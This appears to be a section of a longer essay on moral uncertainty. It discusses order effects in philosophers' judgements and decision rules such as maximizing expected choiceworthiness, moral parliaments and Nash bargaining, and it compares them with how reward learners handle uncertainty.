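Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever order the evidence arrives in, but philosophers' verdicts on the trolley problem depend on the order in which they see the cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found that order affected philosophers about as much as other people.

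Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for conditions under which expertise would help. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged a case in which flipping a switch diverts a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. They also judged a case in which someone saves the five by either pushing a person into the boxcar's path or dropping the person through a trapdoor.

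When the switch case came first, 24 per cent of participants rated switching and pushing as morally equivalent, compared with 45 per cent when the pushing case came first. So for at least a fifth of participants, the order determined whether the two acts seemed equivalent. Among philosophy professors specializing in ethics, the share rose from 26 to 56 per cent when the pushing case came first, although this group was small and did not differ significantly from other philosophers.

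Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were encouraged to think about other versions of each case. They took about twice as long, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion.

Wording also affected how participants chose between a safe programme and a risky one for dealing with a disease or a nuclear accident. When the description said how many people would die, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the risky programme, compared with 32 per cent when it said how many would be saved. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200. But that reading should have had the same effect in the second scenario participants saw, where their answers moved closer to an even split.

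Later studies have confirmed the order effects, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. They also appeared in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. Among respondents who would not push a man off a footbridge to save five people, 84 per cent would divert the trolley when asked about that first, but only 67 per cent when asked about the footbridge first.

General views seem steadier. Bourget and Chalmers found no significant order effect between the footbridge question and the question about normative ethics. Results for moral principles are mixed. In the 2012 experiment, 62 per cent of philosophers in one order and 46 per cent in the other held that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. The later experiment found no such difference.

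Random ordering lets these mistakes average out in a large survey. But if most philosophers first met the cases in the same order when they were students, their mistakes would be correlated.

### Learning one morality first

The order in which people encounter moral views may also matter over a lifetime. In the blog post *Choose*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people absorb a morality from the adults around them, treat it as true for everyone, and do not revise it much when they later learn that other cultures disagree. These disagreements can be large. For example, some societies regard favouring relatives as corruption and others regard it as a duty (Kleiman Weiner, 2017).

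Suppose a child's upbringing favours one view by 100 to 1, and the child later learns that people elsewhere had an equally reliable upbringing that favoured the opposite view by 100 to 1. A Bayesian who started with even odds should return to them, whichever evidence came first. Hanson thinks people rarely return to anything close to even odds, so their early education must count for more than Bayes' rule allows.

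One reader of the post objected that learning about Aztec science does not make a reasonable person unsure about modern science, because some cultures have better-supported views than others. The objection is right that disagreement alone doesn't require equal credence in each view. But scientists from any culture can check a predicted eclipse against the sky, whereas people who rank cultures' moral views usually rely on standards they learned in one of those cultures. Hanson's argument is strongest for beliefs that a person would have been taught whether or not they were true.

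Hanson also argues that moral change usually does not look like rational updating, which should look roughly like a random walk because a Bayesian cannot expect to become more confident of something. If Alice has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism but expects it to be 0.8 next year, her credence should already be 0.8.

This test is less convincing because the rule concerns what people can predict from their own evidence. Someone who has learned a truth will often see a steady trend in hindsight, like the rise in the canteen learner's odds on soup. A society's average opinion can also change as one generation replaces another, so a society is not a single learner. A trend would count against Bayesian updating if people could have foreseen it but did not adjust their credences.

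Hanson sees four ways to respond. People can limit their moral claims to their own culture, admit they did not reach those claims by Bayesian reasoning, become much less certain, or explain why their culture is an exception.

A society can settle on a mistake even when everyone in it reasons well. Suppose people choose between two customs one after another. Each has a private opinion that is right 60 per cent of the time and can see what earlier people chose, but not why. If the first two choose the same custom, the third should copy them even if their own opinion differs, and so should everyone afterwards. Economists call this an information cascade. If the first two differ, their choices cancel out and the process starts again with the third. About 31 per cent of such societies end up following the wrong custom. However many people join a cascade, their agreement is only as much evidence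 as two independent opinions, a likelihood ratio of 2.25 to 1.

Surveys that repeat the same questions about values across countries for decades can show whether national averages are moving closer together. But the averages could converge because countries copy one another, or because they have similar schools, media and levels of wealth. They could also move apart as some countries grow rich faster than others. Neither pattern is strong evidence about what is right without some record of why people changed their minds.

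### Whether moral confidence behaves like probability

Even if moral confidence should follow the rules of probability, people's actual confidence may not. Under one of these rules, finite additivity, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) when A and B cannot both be true, so if one of them must be true, their probabilities add up to 1. Desires need not work this way, because someone can want both tea and coffee very much.

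Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril, in *Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism*, used this difference to test whether moral judgements resemble beliefs or desires. In the main experiment, 355 people in three groups reported beliefs, desires or moral judgements. One dilemma concerned African refugees seeking to enter the participant's country. Each person used a slider to rate only one option, either letting the refugees in or sending them back. The researchers added the average ratings of the two options and measured how far the total was from 100.

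The average distance was 7.0 points for beliefs, 10.8 for moral judgements and 16.6 for desires. Moral judgements differed significantly from desires but not from beliefs. In a Bayesian comparison, the data were about 9.6 times more likely if moral judgements resemble beliefs than if they resemble desires. A direct test of whether moral judgements and beliefs were alike was inconclusive.

In a further experiment with 717 people, desires were closer to additive when they concerned moral dilemmas. Cohen and colleagues had predicted this because they assumed that people want an outcome roughly to the extent that they judge it right.

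The measure has some weaknesses. Because nobody rated both options, the average ratings can sum to 100 even when individuals' ratings would not. If half the participants would have given both options 80 and the other half would have given both 20, each option would average 50. The moral question also asked how appropriate an action was, and some people may have answered with how good they thought it was instead of how sure they were. And someone who thinks it is permissible either to admit the refugees or to send them back could reasonably rate both options highly.

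The experiments did not give participants new evidence, so they did not test whether people update by Bayes' rule. People could hold additive credences at every moment and still give their upbringing as much extra weight as Hanson suspects.

### Disagreement that more data would not settle

Consulting more people should reveal the right answer if they disagree because each of them sometimes makes careless mistakes, but it will only measure the split more precisely if they disagree because the question has no single answer.

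*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025), a study of how people read moral language, helps to separate these cases. It combined three collections of tweets, news extracts and Reddit comments, with over 250,000 annotations by nearly 700 people. The annotators judged which of five values (care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity) each text expressed, not whether the text was morally right.

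Agreement varied widely. For care, pairs of annotators agreed about 86 per cent of the time on tweets but 67 per cent on news (scores of 0.71 and 0.33, on a scale where 1 means that they always agree and 0 means that they agree half the time). Trained annotators labelled the tweets and members of the public labelled the news, so differences in skill may explain part of the gap.

Skorski and Landowska recognize inherent disagreement between people as a separate kind of uncertainty. But their model assumes that each text has one true label for each value, and that each annotator tends to make particular mistakes. It combines the annotators' answers the way a reward learner combines choices.

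Suppose a text is so ambiguous that 60 per cent of careful readers think it expresses loyalty and 40 per cent think it does not. If a model of this kind assumes that each reader is right 80 per cent of the time, a typical group of 10 readers gives odds of 16 to 1 in favour of loyalty, and a typical group of 100 gives odds of about a trillion to one. The extra readers are evidence only that the split is close to 60–40, but because the model is misspecified, they push its probability that the text expresses loyalty almost to 1.

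A real model can lower its estimate of the readers' reliability, but that treats ambiguity in the text as careless reading. To tell the two apart, researchers need many people to read the same text, or the same people to read it on several occasions. The tweets had about four annotations each on average and the news extracts fewer than one and a half, so the data give little information about which individual texts are ambiguous.

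Disagreement among experts poses the same problem. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty* (2026) notes that when experts disagree about the values expressed in an interview, the interview may be ambiguous or the values may be hard to infer. Similarly, the three-way split among philosophers could reflect mistakes about one true theory, or there might be no single true theory to find.

### If there is a moral fact

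Sixty-two per cent of the philosophers who answered the 2020 survey's question on the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism. If they are right, there are moral facts for evidence to reveal, and it makes sense to ask whether a person's credence is moving towards the truth.

Even then, debunking arguments apply to shared intuitions as much as to one person's. *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics* (Mogensen, 2014) examines the kind most discussed in recent work, which starts from the claim that natural selection shaped parts of human morality without selecting for true moral beliefs. Bourget and Chalmers decline to treat their results as a guide to the truth, because it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on it.

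Persistent disagreement does not refute realism either. It is evidence against holding both that realism is true and that philosophers are good at identifying the true theory, because together these claims predict more agreement than the surveys found. A realist can give up the second claim. Many philosophers would not infer from a dispute that one side has reasoned badly. In the 2020 survey, 70 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree.

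### If morality depends on reflection

Lukas Gloor, who thinks moral realism is probably false, sets out an alternative in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. On this account, people can be wrong about their own "idealized values", meaning what they would value if they were perfectly wise and informed. Gloor imagines someone reflecting for as long as they like in comfortable surroundings, with a superintelligent adviser and simulated copies of themselves. A copy could, for example, read the same philosophers in a different order to test whether the order affects its conclusions.

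If Alice's idealized values are fixed, learning about morality becomes close to reward learning. The hypotheses are about Alice, and the evidence consists of her choices, her feelings and the arguments that have changed her mind. The likelihoods are easier to understand because they relate a person's present responses to what she would think later. But nobody has observed the end of this idealization process, so researchers could not calibrate the error model.

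Different people may also have different idealized values. Alice and a friend could each become nearly certain what their own idealized values are and still not agree. In that case, philosophers' failure to converge would not show that any of them lacked evidence.

Gloor argues that idealized values may also be under-defined. Alice might finish one run of the process as a utilitarian and another as a Kantian, or never reach a firm view. The designer must decide whether she reflects alone or with friends, whether she may alter her own mind, and how the adviser words its advice. If several designs are equally defensible and lead to different values, there is no single answer to what Alice really values.

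A learner that became 99 per cent sure that Alice's idealized values were utilitarian would then be confident about something that does not exist. A credence of 0.6 would also be misleading if it meant a 60 per cent chance that utilitarianism was the one right description of her values. A better hypothesis would be that 60 per cent of reasonable runs of the idealization end in utilitarianism. The learner could correctly become certain of that while Alice's values remained undecided.

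The difference affects what Alice should do. If there is a fixed answer she doesn't know, she has a reason to postpone important decisions until she has thought more. If her values are under-defined, further thought may just lead her to one of several acceptable answers. Gloor concludes that there is no ideal time for everyone to stop reflecting and form convictions.

The order effects give this possibility some support, since philosophers reached different verdicts after seeing the same cases in different orders. But a 15-second delay is very different from the reflection Gloor describes. Someone who saw both orders and learned about the effect might settle on one verdict.

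### If several values matter at once

Pluralists hold that more than one thing matters in its own right, such as people's welfare and keeping promises. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 31 respondents wrote in pluralism for normative ethics, and some of those who combined theories may hold a similar view. If pluralism is true, a list of theories that each recognize only one value leaves out the true theory, even if every value that matters appears in one of the theories listed.

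Suppose it is right to break a promise to save a life, but wrong to break one just to give someone a slight pleasure. A learner considers two hypotheses, that only welfare matters and that only promises matter, and assumes that each intuition has an independent 20 per cent chance of being wrong. It then receives correct intuitions about 20 cases, 13 with a life at stake and 7 with only a slight pleasure at stake. Thirteen intuitions favour breaking the promise and seven favour keeping it, so the odds that only welfare matters rise by a factor of 4⁶, or about 4,000.

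If the list had contained 7 cases about lives and 13 about slight pleasures, the learner would have become just as confident that only promises matter. Neither list contained a wrong intuition. The learner's conclusion depended on which cases somebody chose to ask about. A learner convinced that only welfare matters would break promises for trivial benefits.

Reward learners often avoid this mistake because their designers represent rewards as weighted sums, as with the robot arm that carried the cup. A moral learner could do the same by considering theories that give different weights to welfare and promises. The 20 intuitions would then favour theories on which saving a life outweighs a promise but a slight pleasure does not. Cases with intermediate benefits could narrow the range of weights further, but more cases of the same two kinds could not.

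## How decision rules for moral uncertainty use credences

People have to act before the evidence has settled which moral theory is right. In Hänni and Popper's draft, a diner has to order dinner with a credence of 0.8 in a theory that ignores animal suffering and 0.2 in one that counts it equally with human suffering. Philosophers have proposed several rules for turning such credences into a choice. The rules differ most over how much a theory should influence the choice once a person's credence in it is very low.

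### One dinner under five rules

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) treats uncertainty about moral theories like uncertainty about the weather. The expected choiceworthiness of an option A is

EC(A) = Σᵢ P(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

where P(Tᵢ) is the credence in theory i and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of A according to that theory. Hänni and Popper get the score of −90 for meat on the equal-weight theory by subtracting the animal's loss of 100 from the diner's gain of 10. With a score of 10 on the humans-only theory, meat averages −10, against 0 for the vegetarian meal, which MEC therefore recommends.

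Under My Favourite Theory, people should follow whichever moral theory they find most probable. The diner should therefore eat meat, even if the animal were to suffer a thousand times as much.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a moral parliament. The diner's parliament has 80 delegates for the humans-only theory and 20 for the equal-weight theory. The delegates negotiate believing that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to offer the minority something. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. With only two dishes, there is no compromise to offer, so meat wins by 80 votes to 20.

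Suppose the menu also has a cheese dish that scores 9 on the humans-only theory and −5 on the equal-weight theory. If the delegates make no deal, the lottery's expected score is 8 on the humans-only theory and −72 on the equal-weight theory. Cheese scores higher on both theories, so the delegates should agree on it. MEC also favours cheese, with a score of 6.2, but My Favourite Theory still recommends meat.

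Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the debate with a formula that economists use for negotiations, the Nash bargaining solution. The diner chooses the dish, or the lottery between dishes, that maximizes

Πᵢ (uᵢ − dᵢ)^pᵢ

Here uᵢ is the option's choiceworthiness according to theory i, and pᵢ is the credence in that theory. The numbers dᵢ make up the disagreement point, which in a real negotiation is what each party would get if the talks failed. The diner is not in a real negotiation, so someone has to stipulate this point.

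With two dishes, the stipulated disagreement point can determine what the diner should order. If each dᵢ is the worst score available on that theory, the diner should hold a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of meat. The sizes of the 10 and the −90 don't matter, because multiplying a theory's scores by a constant multiplies every option's product by the same amount. If the disagreement point is the vegetarian meal, the diner should order that meal, because any chance of meat would be worse than disagreement according to the equal-weight theory. If the disagreement point is what the diner would eat if morality were not in question, presumably meat, the diner should order meat.

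MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance voting when theories give numerical scores but share no common scale. This rule rescales each theory's scores to have the same variance, then averages them, weighting each theory by its credence. If the diner measures variance over the two dishes, each theory's preferred dish scores 1 and the other scores −1, so the rule selects meat. When cheese is also on the menu, the rule selects cheese.

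| Rule | Choice between meat and a vegetarian meal | What the rule needs besides credences |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Meat | A way of counting theories, and the favourite's ranking of the options |
| MEC | Vegetarian | Scores on one scale that all the theories share |
| Variance voting | Meat | Scores on each theory's own scale, and a set of options over which to measure variance |
| Moral parliament | Meat | Each theory's preferences, rules for voting and bargaining, and an agenda |
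| Nash bargaining | Depends on the disagreement point | Scores on each theory's own scale, a disagreement point and an agenda |

### Where the credences come from

All of these rules take the diner's credences of 0.8 and 0.2 as inputs. Newberry and Ord state that the parliament, like its rivals, takes credences as given, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list them among the inputs to a bargaining problem. Each rule's advice would be the same whether the diner reached the credences by Bayes' rule, copied them from a survey or guessed them.

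Ecoffet and Lehman's trolley-problem agents have the same division of labour. Under MEC, the agent's reward is the credence-weighted sum of the theories' scores, which ordinary reinforcement learning can maximize. But if one theory's scores are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second theory gets a million times too much weight. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore tried two methods that do not need a common scale.

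In the method they call Nash voting, a separate learner represents each theory and spends votes from a fixed budget, and the agent multiplies those votes by the theory's credence. These learners vote tactically. One with only a slight preference may spend everything on it, so a good compromise that is nobody's first choice can never win. The other method is a version of variance voting in which the agent chooses the action a that maximizes

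Σᵢ Cᵢ × [Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)] / σᵢ

Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total choiceworthiness expected under theory i after action a in situation s, and μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ over the available actions. The divisor σᵢ reflects how much the actions typically differ in choiceworthiness under theory i, across all the situations the agent meets. A theory therefore has more influence in situations where the actions differ more than usual under that theory. Training changes the agent's estimates of Qᵢ and σᵢ but not Cᵢ, which the designer sets.

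Szabo and Modgil do change the credences, using a formula that depends on context rather than on moral evidence. If their firefighting robot starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, the factor of 0.1 changes these to about 0.13 and 0.87 for the insulin room but leaves them unchanged for the patient's room.

Using different credences for different options has the odd consequence that MEC can choose an option that every theory considered ranks lower. In another example, the robot considers two versions of utilitarianism. The first assigns a value of 1 to the insulin room and 0 to the patient's room, and the second assigns them 4 and 3, so both favour the insulin room. But if the credences in the two versions are 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin room and 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient's room, the credence-weighted averages are 2.2 and 2.61, and a robot following MEC goes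 to the patient's room.

Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined. At Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men in individual departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into. The comparison explains the arithmetic, but it doesn't give the robot a good reason to reject the option that both theories favour. An unreliable forecast seems a reason to adjust a theory's score for the insulin room, which would leave the robot with one set of credences for both rooms.

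### As one theory approaches certainty

Suppose the diner's credence in the humans-only theory rises from 0.6 to 0.99 and then to 0.9999, as a reward learner's might. The last row of the table changes meat's score on the equal-weight theory to −1,000,000, which makes the stakes on that theory 100,000 times those on the humans-only theory.

| Rule, choosing between two dishes | Credence 0.6 | Credence 0.99 | Credence 0.9999 |
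|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Meat | Meat | Meat |
| Nash bargaining, with the worst scores as the disagreement point | 40% chance of vegetarian | 1% chance of vegetarian | 0.01% chance of vegetarian |
| MEC, original stakes (expected score of meat) | Vegetarian (−30) | Meat (9) | Meat (9.99) |
| MEC, larger stakes (expected score of meat) | Vegetarian (−399,994) | Vegetarian (−9,990) | Vegetarian (−90) |

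My Favourite Theory ignores the equal-weight theory from the start, whereas in a parliament that theory's influence shrinks gradually as credence in the humans-only theory rises. At a credence of 0.6, the humans-only majority should accept any compromise dish that scores more than 6 on their theory, because the lottery would give them 6. At 0.99 they should hold out for 9.9, so they would reject the cheese. At 0.9999 the equal-weight theory would have one delegate out of 10,000, since Newberry and Ord suggest enlarging the parliament to avoid fractions of a delegate. That delegate could win only concessions that barely lower the majority's score, such as the same dish from a kinder farm at the same price.

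Under MEC with the original stakes, the diner switches to meat when their credence in the humans-only theory passes 0.9. With the larger stakes, they should still order the vegetarian meal at 0.9999, because 0.0001 × 1,000,000 is 100 and 0.9999 × 10 is only about 10. A decision can therefore be heavily hedged even when the posterior is highly concentrated, because MEC multiplies each theory's probability by the stakes under that theory.

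Whether the hedge survives further evidence depends on how the evidence accumulates. If each intuition favours one theory by 4 to 1 and the errors are independent, nine intuitions turn even odds into about 260,000 to 1, which is enough to outweigh stakes 100,000 times larger under the other theory. If those stakes were ten times larger still, one or two more intuitions would be enough. But if a shared fault limits the combined ratio to 4 to 1, no number of similar intuitions will outweigh such stakes. So if moral evidence accumulates as a reward learner's evidence does, someone who uses MEC will eventually act on the best-supported theory whenever the stakes are finite. Otherwise, a theory with high stakes can keep its influence indefinitely.

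Credence might also concentrate on a family of similar theories without settling on one member. Newberry and Ord describe someone with a credence of 0.9 in utilitarianism and 0.1 in egoism, on which people should pursue their own interests. If the 0.9 is divided equally among ten versions of utilitarianism, each has 0.09, and My Favourite Theory recommends following egoism. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, propose counting two theories as one only if the person is sure they will never face a choice on which the theories differ.

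MacAskill and colleagues reply that this leaves almost everyone with a tiny credence in their favourite theory. In their example, someone has a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Under this rule, the person should follow utilitarianism even if all 98 other theories condemn what it recommends. The other rules handle this case better, because 98 small groups of delegates can vote together, and splitting a theory into identical copies doesn't affect the Nash solution or the MEC average.

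### The charge of fanaticism

Critics call MEC fanatical because a person's choice can depend on a theory they think is almost certainly false. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) describe a robot in another burning building. It can save a person who has collapsed in the room on the right or try to reach a room on the left, where there is a 50 per cent chance that four residents are trapped. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory, under which left scores −1 and right −2, and 0.01 in a deontological theory, under which left scores −10,000 and right −1,000. The weighted averages are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right.

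Szabo and colleagues define degrees of fanaticism by how small a theory's credence can be while the theory still dominates the decision, and prove that MEC is fanatical to the greatest degree. Their alternatives are to discard the most extreme scores before averaging, or to choose the option with the highest credence-weighted median score. The median rule avoids fanaticism completely, but with only two theories it follows the more probable one, so the diner would again ignore the animal.

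Swamping by improbable theories is hard to avoid under MEC because it results from the rule's main attraction, its sensitivity to stakes. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) describes the two as aspects of the same feature. People wear seat belts because a crash could be serious, even though they probably won't have one, and avoiding meat because it might be gravely wrong seems sensible for the same reason.

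Infinite stakes cause a more serious problem. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does slight harm. He has a credence of 99 per cent in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in an absolutist theory on which lying is never permissible. If lying scores minus infinity under absolutism, its credence-weighted average score is also minus infinity, and under this rule Doug should let the ten people die. The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested either accepting such conclusions or giving fanatical theories a credence that is zero or infinitely small.

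MacAskill and colleagues reject both suggestions. A credence of zero could never rise, but they can imagine evidence that should raise their credence in absolutism, such as all their intellectual peers accepting it after long reflection. Accepting the conclusion would not help either, because Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Both options then have a chance of an infinitely bad score, so MEC can no longer rank them.

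Their main reply is that infinite values cause the same problem in ordinary decisions, such as whether to go to church for a small chance of heaven, so any solution there should also work for moral uncertainty. This shows that moral uncertainty is not the source of the problem, but it does not tell Doug what to do.

Another reply is that the −∞ depends on both theories giving the same value to saving a life. They might instead treat lying as equally bad, with absolutism treating saving a life as infinitely less important than not lying. Doug cannot be sure which comparison is right. Even if his credence in the version of utilitarianism that fits the second comparison is only about 1 per cent of his credence in absolutism, MEC implies that he should lie. This preserves the intuitive answer, but makes it depend on a choice of scale that neither theory supplies.

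Makins would replace the value a theory assigns to an option with how much the person would want that option if the theory were true. An improbable theory could then outweigh the others only if the person would care enormously about its demands. The theories also wouldn't need a shared scale, since all the numbers would describe one person's desires. The drawback is that two people with identical moral credences could rationally act differently because one of them cares less about morality.

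Ramachandran and Amir's reward learner avoids the problem because its designers cap the size of any reward. Philosophers can cap choiceworthiness too, but MacAskill and colleagues say this makes the value of an act depend oddly on past events and leads to bizarre recommendations for anyone close to the limit.

### What Harsanyi's theorem requires

Hänni and Popper defend the form of MEC with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It makes two assumptions:

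- Each moral theory, and the person deciding, ranks lotteries over outcomes in a way that satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility. Each ranking then amounts to maximizing the expected value of some score.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another according to every theory, the person also ranks it at least as high.

It follows that the person's own score U must have the form

U = c₀ + Σᵢ cᵢuᵢ

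where uᵢ is theory i's score and no cᵢ below the sum is negative. MEC satisfies this, with credences as the weights. So does My Favourite Theory, if the person never changes favourites, with a weight of 1 on one theory and 0 on the rest.

The theorem does not require the weights to be credences. Someone with a credence of 0.9999 in the humans-only theory could give the equal-weight theory nearly all the weight without violating either assumption. Hänni and Popper note that any choice of positive weights can be interpreted as MEC if one is free to adjust the credences or the scales. The theorem therefore supports adding up scores, but not weighting them by credence, as MEC does.

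It does rule out a separate Nash bargain for each decision. Suppose a person has equal credence in two theories, and one outcome scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, while another scores 0 and 1. With a disagreement point of zero on both theories, the Nash solution is a fair coin toss. A fair toss maximizes a weighted sum of the scores only if the two outcomes tie, which requires equal weights. If the first theory's score for its preferred outcome doubles, the Nash solution is still a fair toss, but a tie now requires the second theory to have twice the weight of the first, so no single pair of positive weights fits both decisions.

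Nash bargaining breaks the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two lotteries with the same chance of a third outcome never reverse their order. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not count this as an objection in itself, because any real rival to MEC must break one of the axioms. Their objection comes from an example in which James must divide a charitable budget between poverty and animal welfare. Many people in his position want to split the money. If each theory's score rises in proportion to what its cause receives, MEC recommends giving everything to one cause unless the two tie, whereas Nash bargaining can recommend a split in proportion to credence.

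Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, also find proportional splitting attractive, and say that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. With a budget of £10,000 and a credence of 0.9999 in one cause, the other would get £1. But under Nash bargaining, a lottery that gives the whole £10,000 to the second cause with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is just as good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with a lottery. If so, Nash bargaining supports splitting for a reason that those people would not accept.

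### Bargaining over one decision or all of them

Separate bargains can also be worse according to every theory. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to local homeless people. She has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The donation matters far more than the killing under utilitarianism, and far less under common-sense morality. The table gives the utilitarian score first.

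| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, with the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, she should toss a fair coin twice. Her expected score is then 0 on both theories. If she bargains over the two choices together, she should let two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 on both.

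Someone who always follows their current favourite theory can lose out in the same way if the favourite changes. Hänni and Popper imagine a person who makes one decision while the first theory is ahead and another after the second has overtaken it. If each decision has low stakes according to the theory the person is following and high stakes according to the other, the person would do better by both theories' standards if they followed the other theory each time. My Favourite Theory is thus least satisfactory for people whose credences respond to evidence, unless those credences change so early or so late that the important decisions all come before the change or all come after it.

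Under bargaining, Jenny's answer changes with how many choices she puts on the agenda. Newberry and Ord agree that one bargain covering a whole life would remove this problem, but say that nobody could work it out. They suggest convening the parliament only for well-defined choices with significant moral stakes, which is uncomfortable because the answer would still depend on how many choices are included. MEC gives the same answer whether Jenny decides the issues together or separately, provided the theories treat them as separable.

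A parliament that votes on one choice at a time can have cyclic preferences. Suppose three theories have equal credence, and the first ranks three options A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord regard this as close to unavoidable for a method that resists fanaticism. They cite Beckstead's argument that every way of handling uncertainty is too reckless, too timid or inconsistent across choices.

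Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred MEC in 2019. Their published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves open whether bargaining is better or worse than a version of MEC that sets the common scale from the structure of the theories' scores, as variance voting does.

A lifelong bargain would also have to allow for changing credences. Suppose Jenny lets two people die in January, on the understanding that her money will go to reducing extinction risk in December. By December, her credence in utilitarianism has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01 because of new arguments. A new bargain would give that theory almost no influence over the money, so it would not get what it was promised. Keeping the old bargain would mean giving $1 million to a cause favoured by a theory she now thinks is almost certainly false. The rule for shifting weights that Hänni and Popper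 adapted avoids a second negotiation by fixing in advance how much each possible intuition will change each theory's influence.

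## Whether hedging across a fixed list repeats the reward learner's failure

The customer in the canteen wanted to save money, but saving money was not among the reward learner's hypotheses, so the learner put almost all its probability on the customer being indifferent between soup and salad. A person who hedges between moral theories need not be almost certain of anything, but this protects against the learner's mistake only for some kinds of missing theory.

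### The same weighted sum

After observing data D, a reward learner chooses the action a with the highest expected reward:

E[R(a)] = Σᵢ P(Rᵢ | D) × Rᵢ(a)

MEC uses the same sum, with the credence P(Tᵢ) in place of the posterior P(Rᵢ | D) and choiceworthiness in place of reward. The only difference in form is that MEC has no D, because the credences are an input. Ecoffet and Lehman train an agent under many different credences so that a designer can change its credences after training, but the change still comes from the designer and not from anything the agent has observed.

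The sums also differ in where their units come from. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a customer for whom soup is worth 1 more than salad chooses it 73 per cent of the time, and one for whom it is worth 10 more chooses it 99.995 per cent of the time. A learner that knows β can therefore infer how much more soup is worth from how often the customer chooses salad. Multiplying all of a moral theory's scores by ten doesn't change which acts are right according to it, so intuitions about right and wrong are no evidence of the proper scale.

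*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent that cannot learn anything more about its reward function behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average of the candidate reward functions. Someone who follows MEC and will always have a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories therefore acts like someone who is certain of a single theory that gives half weight to each.

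### With the correct theory missing

Suppose a charitable foundation can pay for a hospital, a school or a dam in a poor valley. Its director splits her credence equally between a welfare theory, which favours the greatest total benefit to people, and an equality theory, which favours narrowing the gap between rich and poor. The dam would supply cheap electricity and do fairly well on both theories.

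| Project | Welfare theory | Equality theory | Average with equal credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| School | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Dam | 6 | 6 | 6 |

MEC recommends the dam. Now suppose that both theories are false and that the correct one is not on the director's list.

If she updates her credences, they may concentrate anyway. Suppose she consults her intuitions about 100 cases and assumes that each intuition has an independent 80 per cent chance of being right. If the welfare theory agrees with 60 of them and the equality theory with 50, those ten extra agreements raise the odds on the welfare theory by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. Her credence concentrates on the welfare theory because it is the less inaccurate of the two listed theories, and Berk's theorem describes reward learners settling on a false hypothesis for the same reason. A true theory should have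 agreed with about 80 of the intuitions, but updating by Bayes' rule only compares the listed theories with each other, so the fact that both fall short of 80 does not affect the odds.

Correlated error could keep her from becoming nearly certain. If a shared fault limits the combined ratio to 4 to 1, her credence in the welfare theory will never exceed 0.8. But this would not preserve her hedge, because MEC favours the hospital once that credence passes 0.6. At 0.8, the hospital averages 8 and the dam averages 6, so she would build the hospital, as she would if she were certain.

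If she freezes her credences at 0.5, neither theory comes to dominate. The averages stay at 5, 5 and 6, so if she faces the same choice in a hundred valleys, she will build a dam in every one. She is never overconfident in either theory, but she follows one fixed formula as rigidly as a believer in a single theory would. A consideration missing from both theories gets zero weight, whether or not she updates her credences.

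### The forest and the burial ground

How much harm this does depends on which projects are wrong under the missing theory. Suppose the missing theory is correct and gives weight to the suffering of wild animals, and the dam would flood a forest and drown thousands of them. On this theory, the dam scores −100 and the other projects score 0.

Suppose instead that the animals don't matter but people have strong duties to the dead, and that the hospital would stand on an old burial ground. The hospital then scores −100 and the other projects score 0.

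| What the director believes | What she builds | Score if the forest matters | Score if the burial ground matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of the welfare theory | Hospital | 0 | −100 |
| Certain of the equality theory | School | 0 | 0 |
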